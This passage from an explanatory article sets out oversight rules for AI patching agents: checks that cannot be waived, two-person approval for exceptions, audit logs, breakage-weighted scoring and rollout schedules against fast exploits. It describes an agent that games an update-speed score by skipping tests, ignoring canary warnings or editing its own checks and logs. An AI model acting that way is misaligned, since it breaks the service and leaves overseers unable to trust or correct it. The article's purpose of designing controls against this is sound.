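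This will often take more than three days. If a binding deadline applies, the organization should ask early whether isolation is enough, rather than let the agent rush an irreversible change. Some old equipment can't be patched at all, and the NCSC recommends replacing it or adding safeguards, according to National Technology's *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

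### What may the agent shorten, and who can overrule it?

An agent may shorten the waits between stages, merge the 10% and 50% stages, run the most relevant tests first, and spend less time generating variants of the exploit. It should never waive the following:

- the check that the patch is genuine
- a replay of the exploit, if one is available
- a test of the new version on at least one real machine before wider installation
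- a tested rollback, or a person's approval if rollback is impossible
- the comparison with unpatched machines
- the check that the patch has taken effect

AWS gives its customers similar warnings in advice that Cloudaware reproduces. Its list of common mistakes includes using manual emergency procedures to skip automated steps and abandoning established processes to meet a faster timeline.

An emergency can still justify an exception. At AWS, developers can override the system's block on new installations when they need a change to recover from a serious problem. But S3 requires even emergency work on servers that hold data to pass its safety checks. In one group of S3's data centers, updates needed an operator's help 478 times in 2022 and fewer than 10 times in 2025. The engineers credit better planning and automated checks, though other changes may have helped.

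Anyone on call should be able to stop a patching agent's rollout, but only two named people acting together should be able to skip a required check. One should be responsible for the service and the other for security, because each will tend to worry about a different kind of failure. The agent should not be able to approve its own exception or change its tests, limits or logs.

The log should record the patch and its source, the AI model's version, and the time of each step on each machine. It should also show which tests were planned and which ran, the canary's results next to those of the unpatched machines, and every stop, rollback and override with its reason. Richter (2026) argues in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that autonomous repair requires this kind of transparency. These logs would also give researchers the counts of skipped tests and near misses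 that they currently lack.

### Why should the score count breakages?

Microsoft's labels of current, exposed and critical measure only how recently a device was updated. An agent that works to improve a device's label has no reason to run a test that might delay the update. Goldstein sees the same problem in how companies judge their technology leaders, and suggests that whether the company's systems keep running is at least as good a measure as how much AI the leaders adopt.

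Suppose agents A and B each install 100 patches. A takes one day per patch and breaks the service five times, while B takes two and a half days per patch and breaks it once. If each breakage costs $10,000 and the expected loss from leaving a flaw open is $200 a day, A costs $70,000 in total and B costs $60,000. If attackers are active and the expected loss rises to $1,000 a day, A costs $150,000 and B costs $260,000. The score should therefore weight each day of delay by the risk of the particular flaw.

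Evaluations of the agent should also count patches that leave the flaw open as failures, since these may otherwise look like fast successes. They should count breakages even if they appear months later, and someone other than the agent should record them. The penalty for stopping a rollout at the canary should be very small, or the agent will learn to ignore warning signs.

### What if attackers move within hours?

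Half of the machines on the three-day schedule remain unpatched until at least hour 48. Google has found a criminal system that turns new patches into attacks without human help. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026), Microsoft attributes its shorter deadlines to the speed of AI-built exploits. Goldstein used to let patches "bake in" at other organizations before installing them, but thinks that is now too risky for anyone.

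Whether the schedule is too slow depends mainly on the mitigation. The following estimate uses the earlier formula for attack losses with its figures for active attacks. The attack rate λ is 0.05 per day, an attack costs ten times as much as a bad patch, and one patch in 20 is bad. The estimate also assumes that any mitigation takes effect at hour 2, and that the three-day checks prevent 80% of the harm from bad patches and the 12-hour checks 60%. The 80% and 60% are guesses. Losses are in multiples of the cost of one bad patch. For example, on the three-day schedule without mitigation, the chance of a successful attack within 66 hours is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 2.75), or about 12.8%, which adds 1.28 to the loss. Bad patches add 0.01, for a total of 1.29.

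| Approach | Mitigation blocks 99% of attacks | Mitigation blocks 90% | No mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere at hour 2, untested | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 12-hour schedule, finished by hour 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Three-day schedule, finished by hour 66 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.29 |

If the mitigation is very good, either schedule is better than installing the patch untested. If it is weaker, the three-day schedule is too slow, and the company should use the 12-hour one even if the rules allow three days. If there is no mitigation, the objection is right that both schedules are too slow, and the company should either take the service offline or install the patch everywhere after about an hour of automated tests, including a run on one real machine.

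The estimate somewhat overstates the loss from slower schedules, because it treats the service as fully exposed until the last machine is patched. The agent can reduce exposure further by patching internet-facing machines first within each stage. Most of the loss in the 99% column comes from the two hours before the mitigation takes effect, so a company would gain more by preparing its firewall rules and isolation procedures in advance than by shortening its canary by a few hours.

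None of these approaches helps if attackers got in before the patch existed, as they may have with PHP. Somebody therefore has to examine the evidence the agent saved in the first two hours, even if the patch installs without problems.
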